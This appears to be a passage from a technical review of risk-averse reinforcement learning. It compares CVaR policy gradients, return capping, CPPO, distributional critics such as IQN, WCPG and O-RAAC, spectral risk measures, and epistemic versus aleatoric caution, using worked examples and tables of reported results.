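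1. In 80 of the 400 episodes, the guard follows the true probabilities. In the other 320, the guard follows an altered distribution, with its own probability of being present and its own average fee.
2. The program picks out the episodes with low returns. The cut-off is the true α-quantile, estimated from the 80 ordinary episodes, or the threshold of the worst 20% of the altered episodes if that is higher.
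3. It resets the altered distribution to match the guards in those bad episodes, so expensive guards become more common for as long as they cause low returns.
4. It updates the policy, weighting each episode by the ratio of its conditions' true probability to their altered probability. It keeps these weights between 1/5 and 5.

Exact weights would cancel out the oversampling on average, and at α = 1 the expected update would be the ordinary risk-neutral one. Limiting the weights probably preserves some extra caution early in training, while the larger number of bad episodes reduces noise later, when α is low.

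Only the combination of harder sampling and a relaxed α learned the long route in the maze. Harder sampling alone failed because, like the standard method, it discarded successful episodes.

In a driving task with α = 0.01, the agent followed an erratic car for 30 seconds. The leading car's action was redrawn every 1.5 seconds, with a 0.002 probability of an emergency stop each time, so only about 4% of episodes contained one. CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% by keeping a greater distance and using the accelerator and brake less often. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than ordinary training, even on CVaR.

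The third task was allocating servers to handle user requests, with rare surges in demand. CeSoR kept five servers running and added more during surges, while the standard CVaR agent ran eight all the time. The agent trained for the mean normally ran four, and its users had longer delays during surges.

The method needs at least partial control over the training conditions, and designers have to choose which conditions to vary. Such control is easy in a simulator. On real roads, a researcher can collect more driving data at dangerous hours, but usually can't control when other drivers brake.

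### Using the good episodes as well

Other remedies do not change the environment. In 2024, Luo, Pan and colleagues proposed the mixture method, which combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, so the agent needs to learn only where caution calls for a different action. Luo and Delage (2026) point out in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that this helps mainly when the risk-neutral and cautious policies agree in most states.

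Return capping, which Mead and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes back to the target formula. For a fixed target w,

min(Z, w) = w − (w − Z)₊,

so minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising the mean of returns capped at w. The cap should be the VaR of the best CVaR policy, which is −4 in the maze example. A failure then still counts as −32 and the long route as −4, but an unguarded trip by the short route also counts as −4 instead of 8. Including the guard's fees, the short route's mean capped return is about −8.4. The long route is now best on average, and every episode contributes to learning.

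Like Muni and colleagues' method, return capping can spread the reward over the episode. If k_t is the total reward so far, the payment at step t is

min(k_t, w) − min(k_{t−1}, w).

The rewards sum to the correct total only without discounting. The main difficulty is choosing the cap, because designers usually don't know the best policy's VaR before training.

Kim and Min's predictive CVaR gradient (2024) trains a network to estimate the probability that the current episode will finish in the tail, given the state and the total reward so far. The method multiplies each reward by this probability, so it can learn from all episodes, but only if the predictions are good.

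Luo and Delage use the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. Their objective is

(1 − ω) × CVaR + ω × average VaR,

where ω is between 0 and 1. Both terms have the same value, so ω doesn't change what the agent is trying to achieve. It changes how the program estimates the gradient. VaR, unlike CVaR, allows a correct step-by-step optimisation over risk levels, so the program can evaluate single actions without waiting for the whole return.

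For each episode, the program draws a quantile level between 0 and α. A value network estimates ten quantiles of the remaining return in each state, and the estimate at the drawn level becomes the episode's target. After each reward, the program updates the target as in Bäuerle and Ott's method, then changes the level to the lowest one whose quantile in the new state reaches that target. An action gets a positive score if its outcome falls below the estimated quantile with a probability lower than the current level. The program combines the resulting gradient with the usual CVaR gradient.

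The method works without control over the environment or a known cap, but nobody has proved that the VaR part converges from an arbitrary starting point. Luo and Delage address this by reducing ω to zero during training, after which the method is the ordinary CVaR gradient and has the same guarantees.

The comparison used three tasks. In a maze, the short route crossed a square whose reward had a standard deviation of 30. A simulated lunar lander received an extra random reward, averaging zero, if it landed on the right half of the ground. An agent balancing a pole received noisy rewards if it moved right of centre.

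| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | Lander, α = 0.2 | Pole, α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CVaR gradient | Fails to learn | Learns slowly | Learns slowly, but cautious |
| Predictive gradient | Improves, then fails | Fails to learn | High return, not reliably cautious |
| Return capping | High return, but not always the long route | High return, less cautious than the quantile method | High return, not reliably cautious |
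| Mixture | Not tested | Slightly better than the standard gradient | Faster than the standard gradient, slower than the others |
| Quantile gradient | Quickly learns the long route | Highest CVaR, lands on the left almost every time | High return and cautious |

The comparison favours methods that use every episode. Each update had only 20 episodes, so the standard gradient used just two tail episodes for the maze and four for the other tasks. Luo and Delage also wrote their own implementations of the rival methods, using smaller batches or different training rules than some of the originals. Only the maze required the agent to give up some mean return for safety, because the noise in the lander and pole tasks averages zero and avoiding it does not lower the mean.

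### Constraining CVaR instead of maximising it

A designer may want the highest average return that keeps bad episodes tolerable:

maximise E[Z] subject to CVaR_α(Z) ≥ b.

*Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) derived gradients for objectives that combine the mean with CVaR. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) built these gradients into proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The resulting method is called CPPO.

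CPPO turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. After each batch, it moves the target w towards the VaR and raises λ if the estimated CVaR is below b, or lowers it if the CVaR is above b. The policy update combines the usual PPO gradient with a penalty of λ/α times each episode's shortfall from w. Since the PPO part uses all episodes, the policy can still learn when its worst episodes all have the same return.

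The floor b also changes with each batch, because Ying and colleagues set it to the average return of the worst episodes in the previous batch, counting a larger fraction than α. The constraint thus requires the worst fraction α of episodes to do as well as a somewhat larger fraction did one batch earlier. This pushes the policy to improve, but b is not a safety limit that an owner could fix in advance.

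Ten policies were trained with each method on five simulated robots. The table gives the mean return without disturbance, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Robot | PPO | CPPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 3,372 ± 301 | 3,515 ± 247 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,245 ± 947 | 3,681 ± 1,121 |
| Walker2d | 2,946 ± 944 | 3,194 ± 648 |
| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 183 ± 46 |
| Hopper | 2,726 ± 886 | 3,145 ± 158 |

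CPPO had a higher average than PPO on all five, although the spreads overlap on most. A constraint can't raise the best achievable mean, so PPO must not have reached it. The penalty on bad episodes seems to have made training more effective.

Ying and colleagues then changed the mass of four of the robots without retraining the policies. CPPO generally earned higher returns than the other methods, most clearly on Swimmer and Hopper. Its advantage was also clearest on those two robots when random noise disturbed the agent's observations. When an attacker chose the disturbance using the policy network's gradients, CPPO also did clearly better on HalfCheetah.

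These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they first appear. Swimmer and Hopper are also the robots on which CPPO had the largest percentage lead over PPO before any disturbance, so its higher return under disturbance doesn't necessarily mean it lost less than PPO. Chow and Ghavamzadeh's method lost little return under disturbance, but its return was already low without disturbance, at only 7 on Ant.

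The theory behind CPPO doesn't settle the question either. Ying and colleagues prove that the damage that either kind of disturbance can do grows with the gap between the values of the best and worst states. They use CVaR as a less pessimistic substitute for the worst state's value, but they constrain only returns from the starting states, while the gap is measured over all states. The budgeted-adversary result gives no guarantee for a heavier robot, because the robot can move in ways that had zero probability in the original simulator.

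## How do critics that learn the whole return distribution make caution adjustable?

Most of the policy gradient methods above update only after complete episodes and learn mainly from the worst few. A critic, a learned function that predicts the return from each state and action, can learn from single transitions. Ordinary critics predict only the mean return, which doesn't describe the tail. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of returns, so a program can calculate CVaR or another risk measure from its output. The agent's caution then depends on how the program weights the parts of that distribution.

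### Learning a distribution from single transitions

The distributional Bellman equation relates the return Z(s, a) from one step to the return from the next:

Z(s, a) ≗ R(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′).

The sign ≗ means that both sides have the same distribution. The right-hand side mixes the return distributions of the possible next states, weighted by the probability of each state, then scales the result by γ and adds the reward. Suppose an action earns 5 and then leads with equal probability to the start of FAST or SLOW, with no discounting. Its return is 5 with probability 0.05, 75 with probability 0.5, and 105 with probability 0.45.

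A network cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so many methods learn its quantiles. QR-DQN, a 2018 method, learns N evenly spaced ones. Let q be the current estimate of the τ-quantile and z a sampled return. The quantile loss is

- τ(z − q) if z is at or above q;
- (1 − τ)(q − z) if z is below q.

Each sample above the estimate q pushes it up with force τ, and each sample below pushes it down with force 1 − τ. These pushes balance when a fraction τ of the samples lies below q, which makes q the τ-quantile. For FAST at τ = 0.2, when q is between 0 and 100, the average upward push is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the average downward push is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so q rises to 100. At τ = 0.05, the downward push is larger (0.095 versus 0.045), so q falls to 0.

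At τ = α, the average of this loss is α times the difference between the mean return and the bracket in Rockafellar and Uryasev's target formula, with q as the target. Minimising the loss therefore maximises the bracket, and the smallest possible loss is α × (mean − CVaR). For FAST at α = 0.2, that is 0.2 × (90 − 50) = 8.

During training, z is the observed reward plus γ times a quantile that the critic predicts for the next state. The program compares every predicted quantile with every such target. It usually uses the Huber loss, which replaces the absolute error with a squared one near zero, to keep the updates smooth.

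### Changing which quantiles count

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, made the fraction τ an input to the network, so their implicit quantile network (IQN) can output any quantile Z_τ(s, a). Training draws random fractions between 0 and 1. To choose an action, the agent estimates each action's mean return by averaging the outputs at 32 random fractions, then picks the action with the highest estimate.

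To make the agent risk-averse, the program passes each random fraction τ through a distortion function β before giving it to the network:

Q_β(s, a) = E[Z_β(τ)(s, a)], with τ uniform between 0 and 1.

For CVaR, β(τ) = ατ, which means drawing fractions between 0 and α. FAST returns 0 whenever the distorted fraction ατ is at most 0.1. At α = 0.2, this happens for every τ up to 0.5, so the value is 50, as before.

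Wang's distortion comes from insurance pricing. It converts τ to a position on the standard normal curve, adds η, and converts the result back. With η = −1, FAST fails when Φ⁻¹(τ) − 1 is at most −1.28, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This holds for every τ up to 0.39, so FAST's value is 61.

| Distortion | β(τ) | Setting | FAST's distorted failure probability | FAST's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
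| None | τ | | 0.1 | 90 |
| CVaR | ατ | α = 0.2 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Wang | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η) | η = −1 | 0.39 | 61 |
| Power, for η < 0 | 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1 − η)) | η = −1 | 0.19 | 81 |
| CPW | τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η) | η = 0.71 | 0.045 | 95.5 |

At η = −1, the power distortion gives the expected value of the lower return from two independent episodes. If a trip fails with probability 0.1, the distortion gives failure a weight of 0.19, which is the probability that at least one of two independent trips fails. The power distortion and Wang's distortion give some weight to every quantile, whereas CVaR ignores the quantiles above α.

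CPW stands for cumulative probability weighting, which is part of prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people judge gambles. The value 0.71 comes from experiments on human subjects. In an IQN, CPW moves extreme fractions towards the middle, so it gives less weight to both tails and values FAST above its mean. Prospect theory applies the same formula to the probabilities themselves, which would raise the failure probability to about 0.17 and lower FAST's value to 83. An implementer who copies the formula should check whether it is being applied to the fractions or to the probabilities.

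Dabney and colleagues tried several distortions on six Atari games and compared the agents by mean score, which doesn't show whether their worst episodes improved. Risk-averse agents did much better than the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault, but CVaR at α = 0.1 did somewhat worse on two other games. A risk-seeking agent did clearly worse on three of the six. They suggest that caution may help because an agent that stays alive longer collects more points, but leave the question open.

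Training one risk-neutral critic and choosing α afterwards fails, as *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) explains, because the critic's return distribution for an action assumes that the agent follows the training policy from the next step on. If the agent acts cautiously both now and later, that distribution no longer describes its returns. The critic and the policy have to learn under the same distortion, or the network has to take α as an input during training.

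### An actor with a Gaussian critic

An IQN agent compares all its actions, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as an amount of acceleration. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the actor, that outputs the action directly. The algorithm calculates how a small change in the action would affect the critic's value, and adjusts the actor to raise that value. A risk-averse actor is trained to raise the distorted value instead of the mean.

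Tang and colleagues' method, WCPG, assumes that returns follow a normal distribution, so the critic has to learn only a mean Q and a variance. With fixed rewards, their equation for the variance simplifies to

Var(s, a) = γ² × [average of Var(s′, a′) + variance of Q(s′, a′)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after the next state is known, and the second is the uncertainty about which state comes next. The actor then maximises

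CVaR_α = Q − k(α) × standard deviation, where k(α) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

and φ is the normal density. The multiplier k is 0 at α = 1, 0.8 at 0.5, 1.75 at 0.1 and 2.42 at 0.02. The paper itself prints k(α) = φ(α)/Φ(α), which is wrong: it gives 0.29 at α = 1, where it should give 0, and only 0.79 at α = 0.02.

Even the correct Gaussian formula is inaccurate for skewed returns. FAST has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 30, so its Gaussian CVaR at α = 0.1 is 37, while the true value is 0. At α = 1/3, the Gaussian value is 57 and the true value is 70. Tang and colleagues also prove their gradient formula only for deterministic policies and transitions. Since their rewards are fixed by state and action, the return in that case has no variance, and so there is no risk to avoid.

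They tested WCPG in two driving simulations, an unprotected left turn and a motorway merge. After training, they made the other cars faster or more numerous in six ways and ran 100 trials of each. The table gives the range of results across the six variations. DDPG is the risk-neutral method that WCPG builds on.

| Agent | Left turn: collisions | Left turn: completed | Merge: collisions | Merge: completed |
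| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WCPG, α = 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| WCPG, α = 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| WCPG, α = 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| WCPG, α = 0.6 | 0–3% | 97–100% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| WCPG, α = 1 | 15–26% | 74–85% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 6–20% | 80–94% | 1–5% | 95–99% |

On the left turn, the agents with α at 0.3 or below completed every trial without a collision, but lower settings took longer to finish the turn in the original traffic. On the merge, the most cautious agent avoided collisions mainly by hardly ever merging, although it had completed every merge in the original traffic. DDPG completed far more merges than any cautious setting but had a few collisions.

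The comparison between α = 1 and the lower levels also overstates the benefit of caution. At α = 1, WCPG should behave like DDPG, but it collided on 15% of left turns even in the original traffic, where DDPG never collided. Something other than risk tolerance must have worsened WCPG's results at α = 1.

### Distributional soft actor-critic

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *DSAC*, dropped the Gaussian assumption and combined a quantile critic with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. *OVD-Explorer* (2023) sets out the equations. The distributional Bellman equation becomes

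Z(s, a) ≗ R(s, a) + γ[Z(s′, a′) − c log π(a′|s′)],

where c sets the size of the bonus for variety. DSAC trains two critics and, at each quantile, uses the lower of their two predictions in the target, because a single critic tends to overestimate. A neutral actor maximises the mean of the critic's quantiles plus the bonus. For a risk-averse actor, DSAC applies a distortion function to the quantiles first, and each training run produces a policy for one setting, as *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) points out.

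Ma and colleagues report that DSAC outperformed earlier methods on continuous control, for both risk-neutral and risk-sensitive agents. Its equations suggest that it measures risk imperfectly, for two reasons. The learned distribution includes the bonus for variety, so its tail is not exactly the tail of the reward. Using the lower of the two critics' estimates also adds some pessimism unrelated to the chosen α.

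*Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (2023) describes a different algorithm with the same abbreviation. It learns a Gaussian return distribution to estimate the mean more accurately, not to make the policy risk-averse.

### Learning caution from a fixed dataset

Learning by trial and error is dangerous where failures cause serious harm. *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) therefore trains a cautious agent entirely from recorded data. Its method, O-RAAC, has an implicit quantile critic and an actor. For CVaR, each actor update draws fractions between 0 and α, averages the critic's outputs at those fractions, and moves the action in the direction that raises the average.

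Learning only from recorded data can also make the critic overestimate returns. Its targets include its own predictions for the actor's next action, and the data may contain nothing like that action. If the critic overestimates the action's return, the data can't correct the error, which then spreads to the predictions for earlier states. O-RAAC limits this by training a third network to imitate the behaviour in the data and allowing the actor to make only a small adjustment to the imitated action.

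Armengol Urpí and colleagues first tested RAAC, a version of the method without the offline restriction. A simulated car had to reach a goal quickly, but each step above a speed limit carried a 20% chance of a penalty of 25. The results below are for α = 0.1.

| Method | Mean return | CVaR at 0.1 | Steps above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAAC | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 |
| WCPG | 79.8 | 15.8 | 13 |
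| D4PG (risk-neutral) | 79.8 | 15.6 | 13 |

WCPG drove as fast as the neutral agent. Armengol Urpí and colleagues blame its Gaussian assumption, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the failure. Thirteen possible penalties have a standard deviation of about 36, ignoring discounting. A normal distribution with that spread and a mean of 79.8 has a CVaR of about 16.5, which is close to the true value and far below 48. The multiplier printed in WCPG's paper would instead give about 53, which is above 48, so an implementation that used it would prefer speeding even with a perfect estimate of the variance.

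The offline tests used recorded data from three simulated robots. "Medium" data came from a mediocre policy and "expert" data from a good one. The original simulations are deterministic, so there would have been no risk for a CVaR objective to reduce. Armengol Urpí and colleagues therefore added a 10% chance of a penalty at each step on which the robot ran too fast or leaned too far. O-D4PG and BEAR are risk-neutral offline methods. Each table cell gives CVaR at 0.1, then the mean.

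| Data | O-RAAC, α = 0.1 | O-RAAC, α = 0.25 | O-D4PG | BEAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 214; 331 | 252; 317 | 66; 341 | 15; 312 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 595; 1,180 | 695; 1,185 | 556; 1,010 | 44; 557 |
| Walker2d, medium | 751; 1,282 | 497; 1,257 | 31; 308 | 517; 1,318 |
| Walker2d, expert | 1,172; 2,006 | 670; 1,758 | 773; 1,870 | 1,017; 1,783 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,416; 1,482 | 1,108; 1,337 | 1,008; 1,098 | 1,252; 1,575 |
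| Hopper, expert | 980; 1,385 | 730; 1,304 | 606; 783 | 852; 1,180 |

O-RAAC at α = 0.1 had a higher CVaR than both risk-neutral methods on all six datasets, and a higher mean than O-D4PG on five. This is partly because a robot that leans less is less likely to fall, so its episodes last longer and collect more reward. Without the imitation network, O-RAAC's CVaR was far lower on every dataset.

### Acting on CVaR at every step

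IQN, DSAC and O-RAAC all apply the same distortion to the remaining return in every state. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), Lim and Malik showed that the resulting policy can be optimal for neither static CVaR, which is the CVaR of the whole episode's return, nor nested CVaR.

The rule mixes the two objectives. In each later state, the agent recomputes CVaR at level α to choose an action, as a nested agent would. But the critic passes the full return distribution back to earlier states, whereas a nested agent would pass back only a CVaR.

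An invented example with α = 0.5 shows the effect. At the start, the agent can stop for a certain return of −1 or continue, which leads to A or B with equal probability. At A, the return is 100 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise. At B, the agent can choose a certain return of 0 or a coin toss that returns 30 or −10.

- The per-step agent takes the 0 at B, because the worst half of coin tosses return −10. Seen from the start, going on then has a CVaR of (0.1 × (−10) + 0.4 × 0)/0.5 = −2, so the agent stops and gets −1.
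- The best static policy goes on and tosses the coin at B. Its CVaR is (0.35 × (−10) + 0.15 × 30)/0.5 = 2.
- The best nested policy goes on and takes the 0 at B. The nested value of A is 56 and that of B is 0, so going on is worth 0.

The per-step agent scores −1 on both the static and nested measures, so it does worse than the static agent on the static measure and worse than the nested agent on the nested one. But in Gagne and Dayan's two-stage gamble, described earlier, the per-step rule does find the best nested policy.

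Lim and Malik's correction replaces the fixed CVaR calculation with a threshold that changes as rewards arrive, and it uses a new distributional Bellman operator. In the example, the right threshold is 30. At B, the guaranteed 0 falls short by 30 and the coin toss falls short by 20 on average, so the agent correctly tosses the coin. The best CVaR policy is a fixed point of the new operator, so further updates leave it unchanged.

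*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that Lim and Malik do not prove that learning converges to that fixed point, and that they take the threshold from the learned distribution, so errors in the critic can lead to the wrong policy. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) adds that the correction covers a special setting, where some policy that depends only on the current state is already optimal.

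### Weighting the whole distribution

Moghimi and Ku train agents on static spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of quantiles,

SRM(Z) = ∫ VaR_u(Z) φ(u) du, for u from 0 to 1.

Here φ is a weight function called the spectrum, not the normal density. It must average 1 and never give a higher quantile more weight than a lower one. CVaR's spectrum is 1/α for quantile levels up to α and 0 above that. The Wang and power distortions with η < 0 also meet these conditions, but CPW does not, because its weights rise and then fall.

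Every spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, weighting the mean and the CVaR at 0.2 equally gives FAST a score of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70, the same as SLOW's. Good episodes still affect the score of such a mixture, so it should suffer less from blindness to success.

Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, had already used a mixture of the mean and a tail measure, with an adjustable weight that sets how cautious the agent is. However, their agent maximises this mixture separately in each state, which they acknowledge is not exactly equivalent to their stated objective of a high mean with a limited probability of very low returns.

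Moghimi and Ku's algorithm, QR-SRM, keeps the objective fixed to the whole episode. It alternates between two steps:

1. From the critic's distribution at the start of the episode, it reads off the quantile w_k for each CVaR level α_k in the mixture. With p_k as the weight of that level, it builds the score h(z) = Σ p_k [w_k − (w_k − z)₊/α_k].
2. It trains the policy to maximise the ordinary average of h applied to the total return, using states that also record the reward and discount so far.

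The score h is the target formula with several targets instead of one. Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next if the optimisation in step 2 is exact, but the process can settle below the true optimum. For plain CVaR, a program can avoid this by searching over every starting target, but that search becomes impractical with many quantiles.

A distributional critic can also be used to track how a static agent's caution changes during an episode. If v is the VaR at the start, the risk level in a later state is the probability that the rewards so far plus the remaining return total at most v (with a small correction for discrete returns). In one of Moghimi and Ku's examples, a level of 0.4 becomes 0.5 on one branch and 0.25 on the branch with better prospects. This changing risk level is the adversary's running budget described earlier. Moghimi and Ku use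 it only to explain a finished policy, so they avoid the error in CVaR value iteration.

In a simulated trading task, QR-SRM trained at α = 0.5 reached a CVaR of 0.27 at that level, while an agent trained with the per-step rule at the same α reached 0.14. But the per-step agent had the better CVaR at level 0.2, with −0.36 against −0.44. When both were trained at α = 0.2, it was still slightly better at that level, with −0.17 against −0.21, although its mean return was lower. The per-step agent was thus more cautious than its α indicated, but this did not worsen its tail returns when the intended α was already low.

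The second test was a simulated lunar lander in wind. The table gives averages over five training runs, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Training objective | Mean | CVaR at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, ordinary QR-DQN | 32.7 ± 9.0 | −24.8 ± 23.4 |
| Per-step CVaR, α = 0.2 | 18.5 ± 22.1 | −18.8 ± 31.7 |
| Mean, QR-SRM | 27.4 ± 12.9 | −8.1 ± 17.4 |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.2, QR-SRM | 22.3 ± 12.7 | −13.5 ± 14.5 |
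| Half mean, half static CVaR at 0.2, QR-SRM | 31.7 ± 11.2 | −2.9 ± 20.6 |

The mixture had the best tail and nearly the best mean, but the runs varied so much that the ranking is uncertain. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) later extended the approach to continuous actions and recorded data. The paper reports that the extended method consistently outperforms earlier risk-sensitive methods, including in the offline setting, where O-RAAC applies its distortion step by step.

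### The tail is the hardest part to learn

With QR-SRM on the lander, training for CVaR at 0.2 produced a worse CVaR at 0.2 than training for the mean. Similarly, training O-RAAC on HalfCheetah at α = 0.25 gave a better CVaR at 0.1 than training at α = 0.1 on both datasets, and the results varied less between runs. On Walker2d and Hopper, however, training at α = 0.1 was clearly better. Moghimi and Ku suspect blindness to success on the lander, and Armengol Urpí and colleagues give no reason for the HalfCheetah result. Poor tail estimates are another plausible cause, but neither paper tests this.

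Extreme quantiles are hard to estimate because few samples fall near them. With normally distributed returns and a large sample, an estimate of the 1% quantile is about three times as noisy as an estimate of the median, and an estimate of the 0.1% quantile is about 7.5 times as noisy. A cautious actor relies on these estimates and favours actions whose tail returns the critic overestimates. Because the critic learns from its own predictions, errors in the tail at one state spread to the states before it.

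The number of quantiles limits accuracy too. A QR-DQN critic with four quantiles estimates the return at the fractions 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. For FAST, all four estimates are 100, so the critic misses its failures. Ten quantiles would be enough for FAST, but the safer short cut, which fails once in a million trips, would need half a million. An IQN has no fixed grid, but its smooth output has to approximate a sudden jump in return at a fraction it rarely samples.

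Separately estimated quantiles can also be in the wrong order, with the 5% quantile above the 10% one. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists designs that enforce the correct order, and a 2025 network that learns quantiles together with expectiles, which are related statistics based on squared errors. These may make better use of the data, but they cannot add events that the data lacks. There is about a 90% chance that 100,000 trips by the safer short cut include no failures, in which case a critic trained on them would estimate the CVaR as 100 at every α.

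## Is the agent guarding against chance or against a wrong model?

An agent whose critic has never seen a failure may be cautious about chance, but it still trusts a model that is wrong.

Aleatoric risk is variation in return caused by chance within a known environment. Epistemic risk is variation in expected return caused by not knowing which environment is the true one. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains.

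Suppose designers have two candidate models of an environment and assign them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Policy X returns 0 or 200 with equal chance under both models. Policy Y always returns 110 under the first model and 10 under the second. Both policies have a mean of 100, but all of X's risk is aleatoric and all of Y's is epistemic.

If M is the unknown model, there are three natural ways to apply CVaR:

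- epistemic: CVaR_α over M of E[Z | M]
- aleatoric: E over M of CVaR_α[Z | M]
- pooled: CVaR_α[Z], where both M and the course of the episode are random

| Objective, α = 0.1 | X | Y | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemic | 100 | 10 | X |
| Aleatoric | 0 | 100 | Y |
| Pooled | 0 | 10 | Y |

Adjusting α cannot settle the disagreement. At every level below 1, the epistemic objective prefers X and the other two prefer Y.

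The better choice depends on how often the owner will use the policy. Over 1,000 episodes, X's good and bad results mostly balance out to a total close to 100,000, while Y earns either 110,000 or 10,000. But in a single episode, X returns nothing half the time, while Y never returns less than 10. Methods that plan for the worst model but average over chance therefore suit policies that will run many times.

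### Training on many simulators

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, wanted policies trained in simulation to work on a real robot whose mass and friction nobody knows exactly. Their algorithm replaces the single simulator with a probability distribution over simulators. Each update has four steps:

1. The program draws 240 simulators, each with its own torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia.
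2. It runs the current policy for one episode in each simulator.
3. It keeps the episodes whose returns are in the worst fraction α. (The paper calls this fraction ε.) At α = 0.1, that leaves 24 episodes.
4. It updates the policy using only those episodes, with a standard policy gradient method called TRPO.

Training was unstable when α was low from the start. The updates mainly discouraged bad behaviour, which could stop the agent from exploring enough to find good behaviour. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore kept α at 1 for the first 100 of 200 updates. Greenberg and colleagues later used a less crude version of this method, lowering α gradually to counter blindness to success.

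The main test used a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, with its physical parameters varied over a grid. A return above 2,500 roughly means the robot hops to the end of the episode without falling.

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One average simulator | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Many simulators, α = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
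| Many simulators, α = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Many simulators, α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Many simulators, α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Many simulators, α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Varying the simulator nearly doubled the mean even without any risk aversion (α = 1). Lowering α to 0.1 then more than doubled the 10th percentile and reduced the mean by only 5%. But lowering α did not always help. At α = 0.5 the bad results were slightly worse than at α = 1, and going from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the 10th percentile.

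The paper's stated objective is epistemic CVaR, the average expected return over the worst fraction of models. But the algorithm runs only one episode in each simulator, so a low return could come from either a bad model or bad luck, and the algorithm optimises something closer to pooled CVaR. It would score X at 0 and Y at 10 and choose Y, although X is better under the stated objective. Averaging four episodes per simulator would raise X's score to about 19, enough to reverse the choice. Averaging 100 would raise it to about 82 but require 100 times as many episodes. The mismatch probably mattered little for the hopper, since its returns within one simulator differed mainly because of small variations in the starting position.

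EPOpt can also revise its distribution of simulators. After the policy has run on the target robot, the program draws many sets of physical parameters p and gives each one a weight proportional to

P(observed trajectory | p) × prior(p) / sampling density(p).

It fits a new distribution to the weighted sets and trains the policy again. In one test, the target's mass and friction were far from the values that were most likely under the initial distribution. Five episodes on the target were enough for a policy that returned more than 2,500, and 11 were enough for a good one. TRPO would need more than 20,000 episodes to reach the same level from scratch. This comparison counts only episodes on the target, but a single training run of 200 updates also uses 48,000 simulated episodes.

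### Caution about the model alone

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply the risk measure to the models' expected returns, so chance within each model is averaged out first. They argue that this suits applications such as autonomous driving, where the world is nearly deterministic and most uncertainty comes from missing information. One of their objectives, Bayesian epistemic CVaR, is the first of the three formulas above, with models weighted by the agent's current beliefs. The formula selects models by their expected return, not their probability, although the paper describes it as performance in the least likely models.

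Their other objective is entropic:

−(1/β) log E over M of exp(−β E[Z | M]).

At β = 0.025 this gives 100 for X and 80 for Y. To train a policy on this objective, the program samples models from its belief distribution, estimates the policy's expected return in each, and weights the update toward models where that return is low.

The experiments provide little evidence for either objective. In a small grid world, the risk-averse agent behaved almost exactly like the risk-neutral one. In an option-pricing task, the CVaR agent and the entropic agent at β = 0.001 were overly cautious, while the entropic agents at β = 0.01 and 0.1 behaved much like an ordinary agent. Caution should increase with β, so something other than the objective must have influenced these results.

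Epistemic caution should fade as data accumulate. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how fast this happens when the agent applies CVaR to its beliefs about the model at every step. If the agent has tried its action in some state n times, CVaR lowers the estimated value of that action by about

γ × k(α) × σ/√n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value and k(α) is the multiplier from the Gaussian formula for CVaR, which is 1.75 at α = 0.1. An agent that applies CVaR to chance instead subtracts about γ × k(α) × σ, whatever n is. With σ = 10 and γ close to 1, the aleatoric deduction stays at about 17.5. The epistemic deduction is 3.5 after 25 tries and 0.35 after 2,500.

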